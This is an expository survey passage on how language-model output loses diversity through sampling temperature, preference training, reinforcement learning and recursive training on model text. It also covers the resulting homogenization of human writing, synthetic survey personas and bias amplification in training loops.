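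At T = 0.7, the threshold is 30%. The imbalance between two nearly equal outcomes would settle at 1.16 times its original size, and a token with a probability of 0.1% beside two common ones would settle at about 0.077%. At an effective temperature of 0.2, the threshold is 80%, so a share of 76% would be too low to keep two nearly equal outcomes from diverging widely. The estimate is crude because a page with some AI text may be mostly human-written, and a share of pages is not a share of tokens. But it suggests that the danger depends heavily on how narrow the model text is when it reaches the web.

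Direct evidence on the web's diversity is mixed. Dolezal and colleagues found that more AI text was associated with less variety of meaning but no significant loss of stylistic variety, according to the abstract on the blog Marginal Revolution. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) reports higher diversity scores but less detail in simulated news. Leaving aside the human articles they rewrote, AI-written articles were less similar to human articles than human articles were to one another. The AI-written articles also left out more than twice as many of the people, places and organizations in news agency text as journalists did.

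### A verbal habit that spread through OpenAI's pipeline

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a feedback loop in the company's training and explains why its GPT-5 models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

The main source was a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as ChatGPT's other responses.

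The habit also spread beyond that personality. During training, creature words became more common with and without the Nerdy instructions, at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI describes the loop as follows:

1. The reward favors a playful style, and some of the favored answers contain creature words.
2. The model uses those words more often in its training answers.
3. Some of these answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning.
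4. The next round of training makes the words more likely still.

OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data.

The case confirms that a commercial developer's models can pass on habits through their own output. It resembles a loop with a biased filter more than one with a low temperature, since the words were rare at first and became more common only because the reward favored them. OpenAI did not report how much of the increase came from reused answers and how much came directly from the reward.

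### How preference training concentrates output

Much model text is narrow before anyone lowers the temperature, as Wu and colleagues found with chat models' book reviews.

One explanation is typicality bias. In preference training, annotators compare answers, and developers train the model toward the ones the annotators prefer. A 2025 study by another Zhang and colleagues, which introduced the Verbalized Sampling method, found that annotators tend to favor text that a base model is already likely to produce. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that this holds even among answers matched for correctness. Collecting more preference data doesn't remove the bias, because even a perfect estimate of annotators' preferences would include it.

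The standard mathematics of preference training shows how this resembles a low temperature. The model tries to maximize a reward r while a penalty of strength β keeps it close to the starting model $p_0$. The best solution for a complete answer y is

$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose that the reward combines real quality u with a preference for typical text:

$$r(y) = u(y) + \alpha \log p_0(y)$$

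Substituting this into the solution gives

$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{u(y)/\beta}$$

The quality term cancels among equally good answers, so the training acts like a temperature of β/(α + β) on complete answers. If, for illustration, α = 0.4 and β = 0.1, this temperature is 0.2, and a 60–40 split between two equally good answers becomes 88–12 without any change to the sampler. If the next base model learned only from this text and then went through the same preference training, the exponents would multiply, as they do for sampling temperature.

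Raising T afterward restores little diversity, because the bias acts on complete answers while the sampler rescales one token at a time. The logit gaps between options can also be very large. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose among options that should have been equally likely, and more than 94% of calls produced the same one. In some cases the leading option's logit was more than 14 nats ahead, which is odds of over a million to one. At T = 2 the odds would still be about 1,100 to 1, and reducing them to 2 to 1 would take a temperature of about 20, at which the model would write nonsense.

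In Verbalized Sampling, a user asks a model for several answers and their probabilities, for instance five jokes about coffee, and a program then picks one at random according to those probabilities (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). The method depends on the model still being able to produce the alternatives. These alternatives rarely appear in ordinary answers, so they would also be rare in a training set made from those answers.

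Post-training doesn't always reduce a model's diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that models can be more varied than the text they should imitate, and that supervised fine-tuning can move their diversity closer to that of the text by raising or lowering it as needed.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its diversity

Karouzos and colleagues measured the semantic diversity of answers from 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models after each stage of post-training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt from 15 sets of tasks, at T = 0.6 and top-p = 0.95, and measured diversity by the embedding distances between answers.

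Think and Instruct both went through three stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on example answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning then rewards answers that pass a check. A third version, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows how much each stage changed diversity, in percentage points of the base model's level.

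| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its diversity when it trained on solutions from two other models. Instruct started from the Think model after its SFT stage, and training on broader data restored a median of 40% of the diversity Think had lost by then. DPO then removed much of that gain. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the mix of training data affects when diversity falls, but perhaps not its final level. They recommend drawing training examples from more than two models.

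Other models wrote much of the SFT data, so these results don't cleanly separate the effects of post-training from those of recursion. Think lost diversity during a single round of training on model-written text. We can't tell from the study how much of that loss came from the limited diversity of the teacher models' outputs, because no version was trained on human answers to the same prompts.

The losses also varied in how much they mattered. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement with correct answers only, to see how much of the narrowing came from the disappearance of mistakes. The share of the loss that remained was 83% on a test of following instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and below 10% on one set of programming problems. In creative writing, a judge model preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons, though semantic diversity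 fell from 0.54 to about 0.20. Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on the same task, so a phrase count would have shown diversity increasing.

Lower diversity reduces the benefit of majority voting, which takes a model's most common answer over many attempts. On school mathematics problems, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by 0.4, but Think was already right 93% of the time and had little room to improve. Two models with about 49% accuracy on algebra allow a fairer comparison. The one with twice the diversity among its correct answers gained 15 points from voting, while the other gained 7.

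### Falling entropy in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions, the program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. So the model learns from its own selected output over many small steps.

Entropy often drops sharply during this training. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes work that relates entropy to a covariance between the model's probabilities and the advantage A, which is an answer's reward minus the average reward. In a simple case, each step shifts the logit of every answer by ηA, where η is a small number. The entropy then changes by

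$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log p, A)$$

Entropy falls when the answers a model already favors earn above-average rewards. For example, suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the correct answer earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. A small update with step size η lowers entropy by about 0.17η nats if the first answer is correct, but raises it by about 0.12η nats if the third is. A model with some skill tends to favor correct answers, so entropy usually falls.

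Losing diversity reduces exploration. Suppose a problem needs an unusual method and the model samples eight solutions. If the model tries that method 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance that all eight samples miss it. If it tries the method 1% of the time, the chance is 92%. When all eight fail, they receive the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) summarizes theoretical work that similarly concludes that low diversity weakens the training signal and eventually hurts performance.

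The timing of a drop in entropy seems to matter. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models did worse if entropy was low throughout training, but that a drop in the last steps had little effect. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that performance could keep rising without a fall in entropy, and that models with a more severe entropy collapse were also more poorly calibrated.

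Simple remedies for entropy collapse have limits. According to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), sampling the practice solutions at a higher temperature delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025), rewarding entropy directly made it explode and destabilized training.

### Whether reinforcement learning removes abilities

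Researchers often measure lost diversity with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the base models solved more once k reached the tens or hundreds.

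For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, while the trained model solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. On a single attempt, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 10%. With seven or more attempts at each problem, the base model solves more on average, and with 100 it almost always solves both.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@k also credits right answers reached through faulty reasoning, which a base model has many chances to produce in hundreds of attempts. When the researchers required both the reasoning and the answer to be correct, reinforcement learning helped at every k. This weakens the claim that training removes real abilities, although a model could reason better and still use fewer methods.

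The limit may also depend on which problems the model practices. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the hardest problems, which most need new methods, give no reward to learn from because every attempt fails. It argues that a suitable sequence of problems can teach a model to solve problems that its base model could not.

### Less varied text from newer ChatGPT models

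If recursive training were already affecting commercial models, newer releases might produce less varied text than older ones. In *Experimental evidence of progressive ChatGPT models self-convergence*, Xylogiannopoulos, Xanthopoulos and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT models using a text-similarity measure and found that recent releases produced less varied text, even at T = 1. They suggest that model-written web text in the training data may be the cause.

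The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because successive releases differ in post-training as well as pretraining data. Olmo 3 lost about two thirds of its semantic diversity during post-training, while the base model stayed the same. More intensive post-training could therefore produce the reported decline even if the pretraining data contained no model text. Sampling at T = 1 doesn't rule this out, because it reproduces the model's own distribution, including any narrowing from post-training.

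Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) face the same difficulty in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, which studies a related trend, the growing similarity between different companies' models since 2023. They say their method can't account for distillation, shared training data or common training techniques.

### The case that collapse results do not apply

Xie and Hu consider model collapse a practical risk wherever developers repeatedly reuse synthetic data, and write that even a small proportion of such data can cause collapse. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues argue that the most alarming results depend on conditions that no leading developer creates.

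Schaeffer and colleagues list five conditions that a realistic experiment should meet. Computing power, the amount of data and data quality should all increase from one model to the next. Synthetic data should accumulate alongside human data instead of replacing it, and the human share should gradually decline. Many of the best-known experiments fail this test because they delete all earlier data after each round. Schaeffer and colleagues also knew of no leading model that had started from its predecessor's weights.

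Conflicting definitions of collapse make the danger look clearer than it is. In one experiment, Alemohammad and colleagues trained a face generator on an accumulating mix of real and synthetic images. Its error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

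Schaeffer and colleagues also estimate how long a total collapse would take. For a model that copies the frequencies in D samples from the previous one, the expected number of generations until only one outcome remains is proportional to

$$D \times H$$

where H is the entropy of the original distribution. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before they noticed anything.

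This estimate covers only losses from chance, not those from a low temperature. It also treats all text as one large sample, although many contexts have only a few examples.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) objects that many reassuring results concern the average error over many hypothetical runs of the loop, while a developer trains only one series of models. In the paper's example, the diversity of the final model vanishes with probability one. The mathematical guarantees for accumulation also hold only under certain conditions, and *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) constructs cases outside those conditions where collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

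The two sides disagree less about diversity than their language suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues expect average performance to hold up, but also expect models to lose rare content, with much of the harm falling on minority groups. They don't know how much will disappear or how quickly. They limit their argument to pretraining and acknowledge that other settings may matter, so it has little bearing on losses in post-training.

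### What selection and computation add

A second line of criticism holds that model text can contain more than the model that wrote it had learned. In *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* (2025), Gwern describes several ways this happens:

- A user may give a model private documents, and the answer then contains information that no other developer has.
- An older model may have learned from books or websites that are no longer available for training.
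- A person who picks one output from 1,024 adds up to 10 bits of information about what is good.
- A model may spend a lot of computation on an answer, for example by calling a chess program, and a later model can learn the result directly.

Gwern's best example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that reached superhuman strength by learning from games against itself. AlphaZero needed no human examples because the rules of the game determined who won. Language models can also improve by training on their own output, as Qwen3-30B-Instruct did in Zhang and colleagues' programming experiment.

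These arguments refute the idea that training on model text must make a model worse, but they don't show that its output stays varied. Selection also reduces variety, and strong selection does so quickly. Suppose one kind of answer makes up 10% of a model's output and a judge always prefers it. If the developer keeps the best of eight samples, that kind will make up 57% of the selected text, and 99.9% after a second round. This may be right for a chess move, but for a story or a political question it replaces a range of answers with the judge's preference.

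### What would show that recursion is the cause

Recursion and post-training lead to different predictions, so researchers could separate them.

| Comparison | If recursion narrows models | If only post-training does |
|---|---|---|
| Base models from successive years | Newer models are less varied | No consistent decline |
| Pretraining with and without model text, then identical post-training | The model without it stays more varied | Both end up equally varied |
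| Topics with much or little AI text on the web | Larger losses where AI text is common | Losses unrelated to the amount of AI text |
| Synthetic pretraining text written at T = 0.7 or T = 1 | The colder text gives a narrower model | Little difference |

Comparing old and new base models would be the easiest test, because developers have already released many of them. But newer models are also larger and train on differently filtered data, which could affect diversity too. Training matched pairs of models, one with AI text in its data and one without, would give a much clearer answer. The two datasets would need the same size, topics and quality, because removing AI text could otherwise change those as well and affect the result.

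Only one of these tests, varying the temperature of the synthetic text, would address temperature decay itself. An equal loss at T = 0.7 and T = 1 would suggest that the cause is the model text or its selection rather than the sampler. Researchers would then have to repeat the process for several generations, with the same post-training each time, to find out whether the loss compounds.

Distillation needs its own test because it is both post-training and a form of recursion. A developer could collect answers to the same prompts from human writers, one teacher model and many teacher models, then fine-tune a separate copy of one base model on each set. If the human answers reduced the diversity of the model's outputs as much as the single teacher's answers did, the loss would come from fine-tuning itself.

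## Effects on people who use the models

Narrow output could affect users in several ways. A model may give the same few answers to everyone who asks. Its users' work may become more alike, which is what most authors mean by homogenization. The language or views of some groups may also disappear from what people write and read. Each effect can happen without the others. Repeated answers make users' work more alike only if users ask similar questions and keep the answers they get, and everyone's style can converge without one group losing more than the rest.

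Nearly all the research on these effects examines the use of models, not recursive training. These studies compare people with and without AI, or models with people, and never retrain a model on the results. They can show what users lose when output is narrow, but not whether a low temperature or a training loop made it narrow.

### Similar answers from different models

If one model repeats itself, users could perhaps restore variety by each choosing a different one. Wenger and Kenett tested this with 22 models and 102 people in *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), later published as *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026). Models and people took the same three creativity tests: listing unusual uses for everyday objects, writing a chain of associated words, and naming ten unrelated words. The statistical comparison used one model from each of seven companies, so similarities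 between models from the same company could not explain the result.

Individually, the models did about as well as people, scoring slightly higher for originality on two tests and slightly lower on the word chains. But as a group they gave much less varied answers. The table gives the average embedding distance between two respondents' answers, so a higher number means more variety.

| Test | Models | People |
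|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Word chains | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Part of the difference comes from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett compared only one-word uses, the gap on the first test shrank from 0.28 to 0.14 but remained statistically significant.

Changing the prompt restored some of the variety. Telling the models to be as bold and original as possible, and promising $200 for the best score, raised their figure for unusual uses to 0.576, about two fifths of the way to the human level. Telling them to be bland and unoriginal also raised it, to 0.492, so some of the gain may come from moving the models away from their default instructions. More random sampling was less useful because it made the models write nonsense, according to Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output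 more uniform*. In *IDEAFix* (2026), which asked models for innovative ideas, some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but different models' ideas still clustered around digital technology.

Models from different companies may also be converging. Patel and colleagues compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, all sampled at T = 1 without truncation. On prompts asking for unusual uses, the average distance between models from different companies fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On 100 open-ended requests from real users, it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. They collected only one answer per prompt from each model, so they couldn't measure how much any single model repeats itself.

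### Better stories that resemble one another

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early experiment on how AI-generated ideas affect people's own writing. In the experiment, 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, another could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers had used AI.

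When writers had up to five ideas available, their stories scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which meant suitability for the audience and potential as a book. The writers who scored lowest on a word test of creativity beforehand gained the most, and their stories scored up to 22.6% higher for enjoyment. The most creative writers gained almost nothing.

The stories also became more alike. On a 100-point scale of embedding similarity, a story's similarity to the rest of its group rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and by 0.72 with up to five. Each increase is about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores among people working alone. Additional ideas from the same model improved the stories but did little to restore variety. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer is better off using AI but together they produce a narrower range of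 stories.

*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) disputes that this trade-off is inherent to AI. It extends the experiment with 300 plots written by ten AI personas and concludes that the convergence may come from giving every writer the same setup.

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies and found that, on average, AI use made people's work more alike by a small but statistically significant amount. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the difference at 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen AI-assisted piece would be more similar to its peers than a randomly chosen unassisted piece is to its own about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI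 had no effect.

The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker in open-ended exercises. It also appeared outside the laboratory, in comparisons of essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. A few experiments suggest that people's ideas stay more alike even after they stop using the tool, but de Rooij and Biskjaer consider this tentative because there are so few studies. The average effect may also be a poor guide to any particular product. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that existing studies cover only a few fixed combinations of tools, tasks and users.

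De Rooij and Biskjaer describe their result as a reorganization of creative diversity, not a loss of creativity, because a person's work can improve while becoming more like other people's. Ghafouri (2025), in *A Theory of Information, Variation*, likewise argues that homogenization is only the first stage of a more complex process. Ghafouri's claim is theoretical, and the experiments are too short to test it.

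### Ideas and wording

The amount of convergence seems to depend on what the model contributes. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked native and non-native speakers to write metaphors in English. Some worked without AI, others received AI suggestions for both the metaphor and a short explanation of it, and the rest thought of a metaphor themselves and used AI only for the explanation. The table shows how similar each metaphor was, on average, to the others in its group, so a lower number means more variety.

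| Help from AI | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Metaphor and explanation | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| Explanation only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Metaphors became clearly more alike only when AI suggested them. Non-native speakers wrote a more varied set of metaphors than native speakers without AI, but the difference was not detectable when AI supplied the ideas. This is weak evidence that AI narrowed the gap, because a direct test of that change was not significant.

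Non-native speakers could work with the AI in their own language, and 84 of 228 did. Their metaphors were the most varied of all, which suggests that cultural variety can persist within smaller language communities even when everyone uses the same model. But they chose the language themselves, so other differences between the writers could explain the result.

Polishing still affected the explanations. When Dong and Yakura compared each metaphor together with its explanation, the polished texts were more alike than those written without AI. Here too, individual writers have an incentive that works against collective variety, because independent raters gave higher creativity scores to writers who had received AI ideas.

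Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, compared the personal statements of 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words but contained less varied ideas, both within an essay and between applicants. Raters still found the later essays more creative. Many things besides AI differ between the two periods, but three controlled experiments reproduced the pattern.

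The loss of variety is larger when a model writes the whole essay. According to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), Moon, Green and Kushlev had earlier found that human essays added about two to eight times as much variety of meaning as GPT-4 essays.

### What AI editing does to writing style

The largest study of style is *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. It uses seven datasets with more than 880,000 texts and combines observations of real writing with controlled rewriting.

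In the observational part of their study, Sourati and colleagues examined Reddit stories, local news from the site Patch and abstracts of computer science preprints from January 2018 onward. They scored the complexity of each text's writing and measured how widely the scores varied each month. They also used a detector to estimate how many of the texts AI had written.

| Source | Variance before ChatGPT | Immediate change at launch | Trend after launch | Does AI use predict later variance? |
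|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | No clear change | Turned downward | Yes |
| Patch news | Rising slightly | Sharp drop | Turned downward | No |
| Preprint abstracts | Already falling | No clear change | Fell faster | Yes |

The last column comes from Granger tests, which check whether past AI use helps predict variance better than past variance does alone. They can show that one trend precedes another, but not that it causes the other. A change in who posts on Reddit, for example, could produce a similar pattern. The tests also have little data from after ChatGPT's launch. The Patch series ends a year after the launch, and the Reddit test looks back 20 months with only two years of data after it.

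The rewriting experiment gives much better evidence of causation. Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and gave GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro neutral requests, such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar. They report that the variance of writing complexity fell by 21–50%. Of the twelve combinations of source, model and request in the main results, ten show a statistically significant fall and one shows an uncertain fall. In the twelfth, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts, variance rose by 23%.

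Each rewrite was compared with its own original, so the editing itself must have caused these changes. It is less clear how much of the decline online has the same cause, because real writers can reject a model's edits or ask for a particular style, and many now use newer models.

The edits seem to have preserved the meaning, since 87% of the similarity scores between originals and rewrites were above 0.95. But the scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because they came from OpenAI embeddings, which can rate quite different texts as similar. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, which also used OpenAI embeddings, stories by people working alone scored about 0.83 against AI ideas on the same topic that the writers had never seen.

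### Weaker clues about the author

A person's writing style carries information about who they are. Sourati and colleagues collected texts by people whose age, politics, personality or other traits were known, and trained classifiers to predict those traits from the writing. They then applied the classifiers to AI-edited versions of the texts. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are lowered by both false alarms and misses.

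| Trait | Original text | After AI editing | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 |

Scores fell by about 0.06 on average, and predictions of age became barely better than guessing. The classifiers also more often mistook people whose text had been edited for older people, men and Democrats, and rated them as less empathic.

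Editing also caused this drop, but the clues may have changed form instead of disappearing. The classifiers had learned only from original texts. If training them on edited texts restored some of their accuracy, that would show that clues remained.

The third study looks for the reason by measuring how well particular kinds of words still match particular traits. Its results need the most care because Sourati and colleagues count a link as lost when it stops being statistically significant, which can happen after a very small change. For example, the correlation between valuing loyalty and using friend-related words fell only from 0.075 to 0.060. The difference between men and women in the use of negative emotion words shrank more clearly, from 0.25 to 0.09 standard deviations. Other links remained intact, such as the one between valuing purity and using religious words.

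Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that weaker clues about a writer could protect people from surveillance and discrimination. Weaker clues could also hide signs of depression from a clinician or distort research that infers attitudes from language.

Some people may resist the common style. Mezeklieva's *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (2026) studies how language could change if writers avoid words that readers associate with AI, as some reportedly do. Avoiding these words could slow the convergence, but if everyone drops the same ones, their writing may become more alike in a new way.

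### Simulated people and synthetic datasets

Some users need a model's outputs to vary. A researcher may ask a model to answer a survey as hundreds of different people, for instance to test a questionnaire cheaply. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces the idea of such "silicon samples" to Argyle and colleagues, who reproduced overall patterns in US political surveys by giving a model demographic descriptions.

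Later studies found that the averages of simulated survey answers can look right even when the spread is wrong. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) summarizes evidence that variances and relationships between answers differ from those in real surveys, and that simulated members of the same group sound too much alike. The wrong spread can mislead even a researcher who wants only an average, because the sample size a survey needs grows with the square of the standard deviation. If simulated answers show half the true standard deviation, a researcher who uses them to choose a sample size will recruit a quarter of the people needed.

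Giving models more information about each person helps only partly. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes 19 preregistered studies in which models imitated specific people using detailed data about them. The correlation between the simulated and real answers averaged about 0.2, which corresponds to explaining about 4% of the variation between people. In a separate comparison with 67,201 people in 74 countries, models reproduced most differences between demographic groups but only about half of the cultural dimensions.

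*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that models describe the distribution of opinions in a group better than they simulate its members. A user could therefore ask for the distribution and draw answers from it at random, as in Verbalized Sampling. Fine-tuning on survey data and using interviews with real people also improve the simulations, but both require the human data that a silicon sample was supposed to replace.

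Dong and Yakura tested whether raising the temperature would make the models' answers more varied on the metaphor task. They gave three models the real participants' backgrounds and varied T from 0.5 to 2. Every simulated group was less varied than every human group. On the usual similarity score, where lower means more varied, the simulations leveled off at about 0.50 as T rose, while even the people who had received AI ideas scored about 0.46. Only GPT-4o mini at T = 2 went below that plateau, and about one in seven of its words was gibberish. Asking the models to write in the participants' native languages and then translate also helped, but not enough to reach the human range.

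Temperature has a larger effect on the vocabulary of a synthetic dataset. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had a small Qwen model complete the openings of human-written biographies. At low temperatures, the vocabulary was much less varied than in the originals. It came close to the human level at T = 0.9 and exceeded it at T = 1.2, but the content at T = 1.2 was further from human text. Developers can therefore raise the temperature, up to a point, to make a dataset's wording more varied, but Dong and Yakura's results suggest that this does not work for ideas.

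### Dialects, minority views and rare facts

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) warns that models could make marginal forms of language less visible and suppress usage that expresses a particular group's perspective. This is plausible, since typicality bias in preference training favors familiar text. Direct evidence is limited, because a fall in overall variety could mean either that everyone moved toward a common style or that one group's usage disappeared.

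Two of the studies found uneven effects. Moon and colleagues found that the trends in college essays were strongest among minoritized applicants, and Sourati and colleagues found that edited texts shifted toward the style of particular groups. Neither study measured the loss of a dialect. That would require counting the dialect's distinctive grammar and vocabulary in its speakers' texts before and after editing, and comparing the results with those for equally rare features of standard English.

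There is even less evidence on rare facts. The AI-written news articles described earlier left out details that journalists kept, but this is far from evidence of a knowledge collapse across society.

### Bias that grows in a training loop

Recursive training could make such losses cumulative, and a few studies examine this directly. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) conclude in *Fairness Feedback Loops* that training on synthetic data amplifies bias, through a process they call model-induced distribution shift.

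The sampler affects how fast this happens. *Data Feedback Loops* finds that the amount of amplification depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. Low-temperature outputs differ from such samples because they favor likely continuations. Suppose a model continues nurses' biographies with "she" 80% of the time and "he" 20% of the time. With perfect learning and untruncated sampling, later generations keep that ratio at T = 1, but at T = 0.9 the share of "she" rises to 91% after five generations and 98% after ten.

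Proskurina and colleagues ran a loop of this kind. They fine-tuned the Qwen model on 27,752 human biographies, spread evenly over 28 occupations, and then trained it for five rounds on biographies it had generated at T = 0.9. In some runs the model continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography, and in others it wrote a new biography after seeing three human examples. The gender gap in the table reflects how differently the model recognizes the occupations of men and women. The last column is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Before the loop began, the gender gap was 13.2 and MMLU accuracy was 42.1%.

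| Starting weights each round | Source of the text | Gender gap after five rounds | MMLU after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous round's | Human openings | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Previous round's | Human examples | 13.5 | 24.6% |
| Original | Human openings | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| Original | Human examples | 18.9 | 37.3% |

The gap ended higher in all four loops, though only slightly in one. In that loop, it rose to 18.8 in the second round and then fell almost to its starting value, while the model's score on general knowledge fell to chance. Another test, which counts how often the model prefers a stereotyped sentence, showed no steady trend.

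Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before the usual signs of model collapse appear. The first round supports this conclusion, since the gap widened to between 15.8 and 17.5 while MMLU fell by less than two points. In later rounds, MMLU also fell considerably in the loops that carried their weights forward. They also cite improving perplexity, but they measured it on each round's own training text, so the improvement may only mean that the synthetic biographies had become easier to predict. Because every loop used T = 0.9, the experiments do not establish how much of the added bias untruncated sampling would have prevented.

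## Whether the loss of diversity is a safety problem

Narrow output becomes a safety problem when it leads to harm that is severe, affects many systems at once, is hard to notice or is hard to undo. If a training loop erased a rare drug interaction from a model's medical advice, the resulting harm could meet all four conditions. A model that writes ten similar poems or stops using a rare adjective is a worse tool, but it endangers no one.

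Researchers have made four arguments that a loss of diversity can cause such harm. The best supported is that different models make the same mistakes, so they can fail together. The next is that a model is a poor judge of another model that resembles it. The third is that bad traits grow when models train on their own output, but experiments that tested this directly mostly found that they don't, except under one kind of training. The fourth, that human knowledge will shrink or stop changing, has the most serious implications but rests mainly on mathematical models. Hardly any of the evidence for these arguments comes from experiments that varied the sampling temperature.

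### Shared mistakes

Suppose ten companies each run a model that has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. They will average one failure every ten days, whether the models are independent or identical. But identical models would all fail together one day in a hundred on average, while independent ones would almost never all fail on the same day. Correlated failure is therefore a safety problem when a joint failure is worse than the same number of separate ones, for instance because each system was meant to back up the others.

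Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* that monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can also do harm when nothing unusual happens. If every employer ranks applicants with the same tool, the overall quality of hiring can fall, even though the tool is more accurate than the method each employer used before.

In an example with invented numbers, two firms each hire one of three applicants, one of whom is much better than the other two. The firms choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked applicant on its list who is still available. A human recruiter ranks the best applicant first 50% of the time, second 25% and third 25%. The tool ranks that applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%.

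If both firms use the tool, they share one ranking, so one of them hires the best applicant whenever the tool puts that person in the top two, which is 80% of the time. If each firm uses its own recruiter, the first firm hires the best applicant 50% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm, using an independent ranking, hires the best applicant from the remaining two 62.5% of the time, so one of the firms hires the best applicant 81.25% of the time overall. The table shows one firm's chance of hiring the best applicant.

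| This firm uses | Other firm uses a recruiter | Other firm uses the tool |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| The tool | 47.5% | 40.0% |

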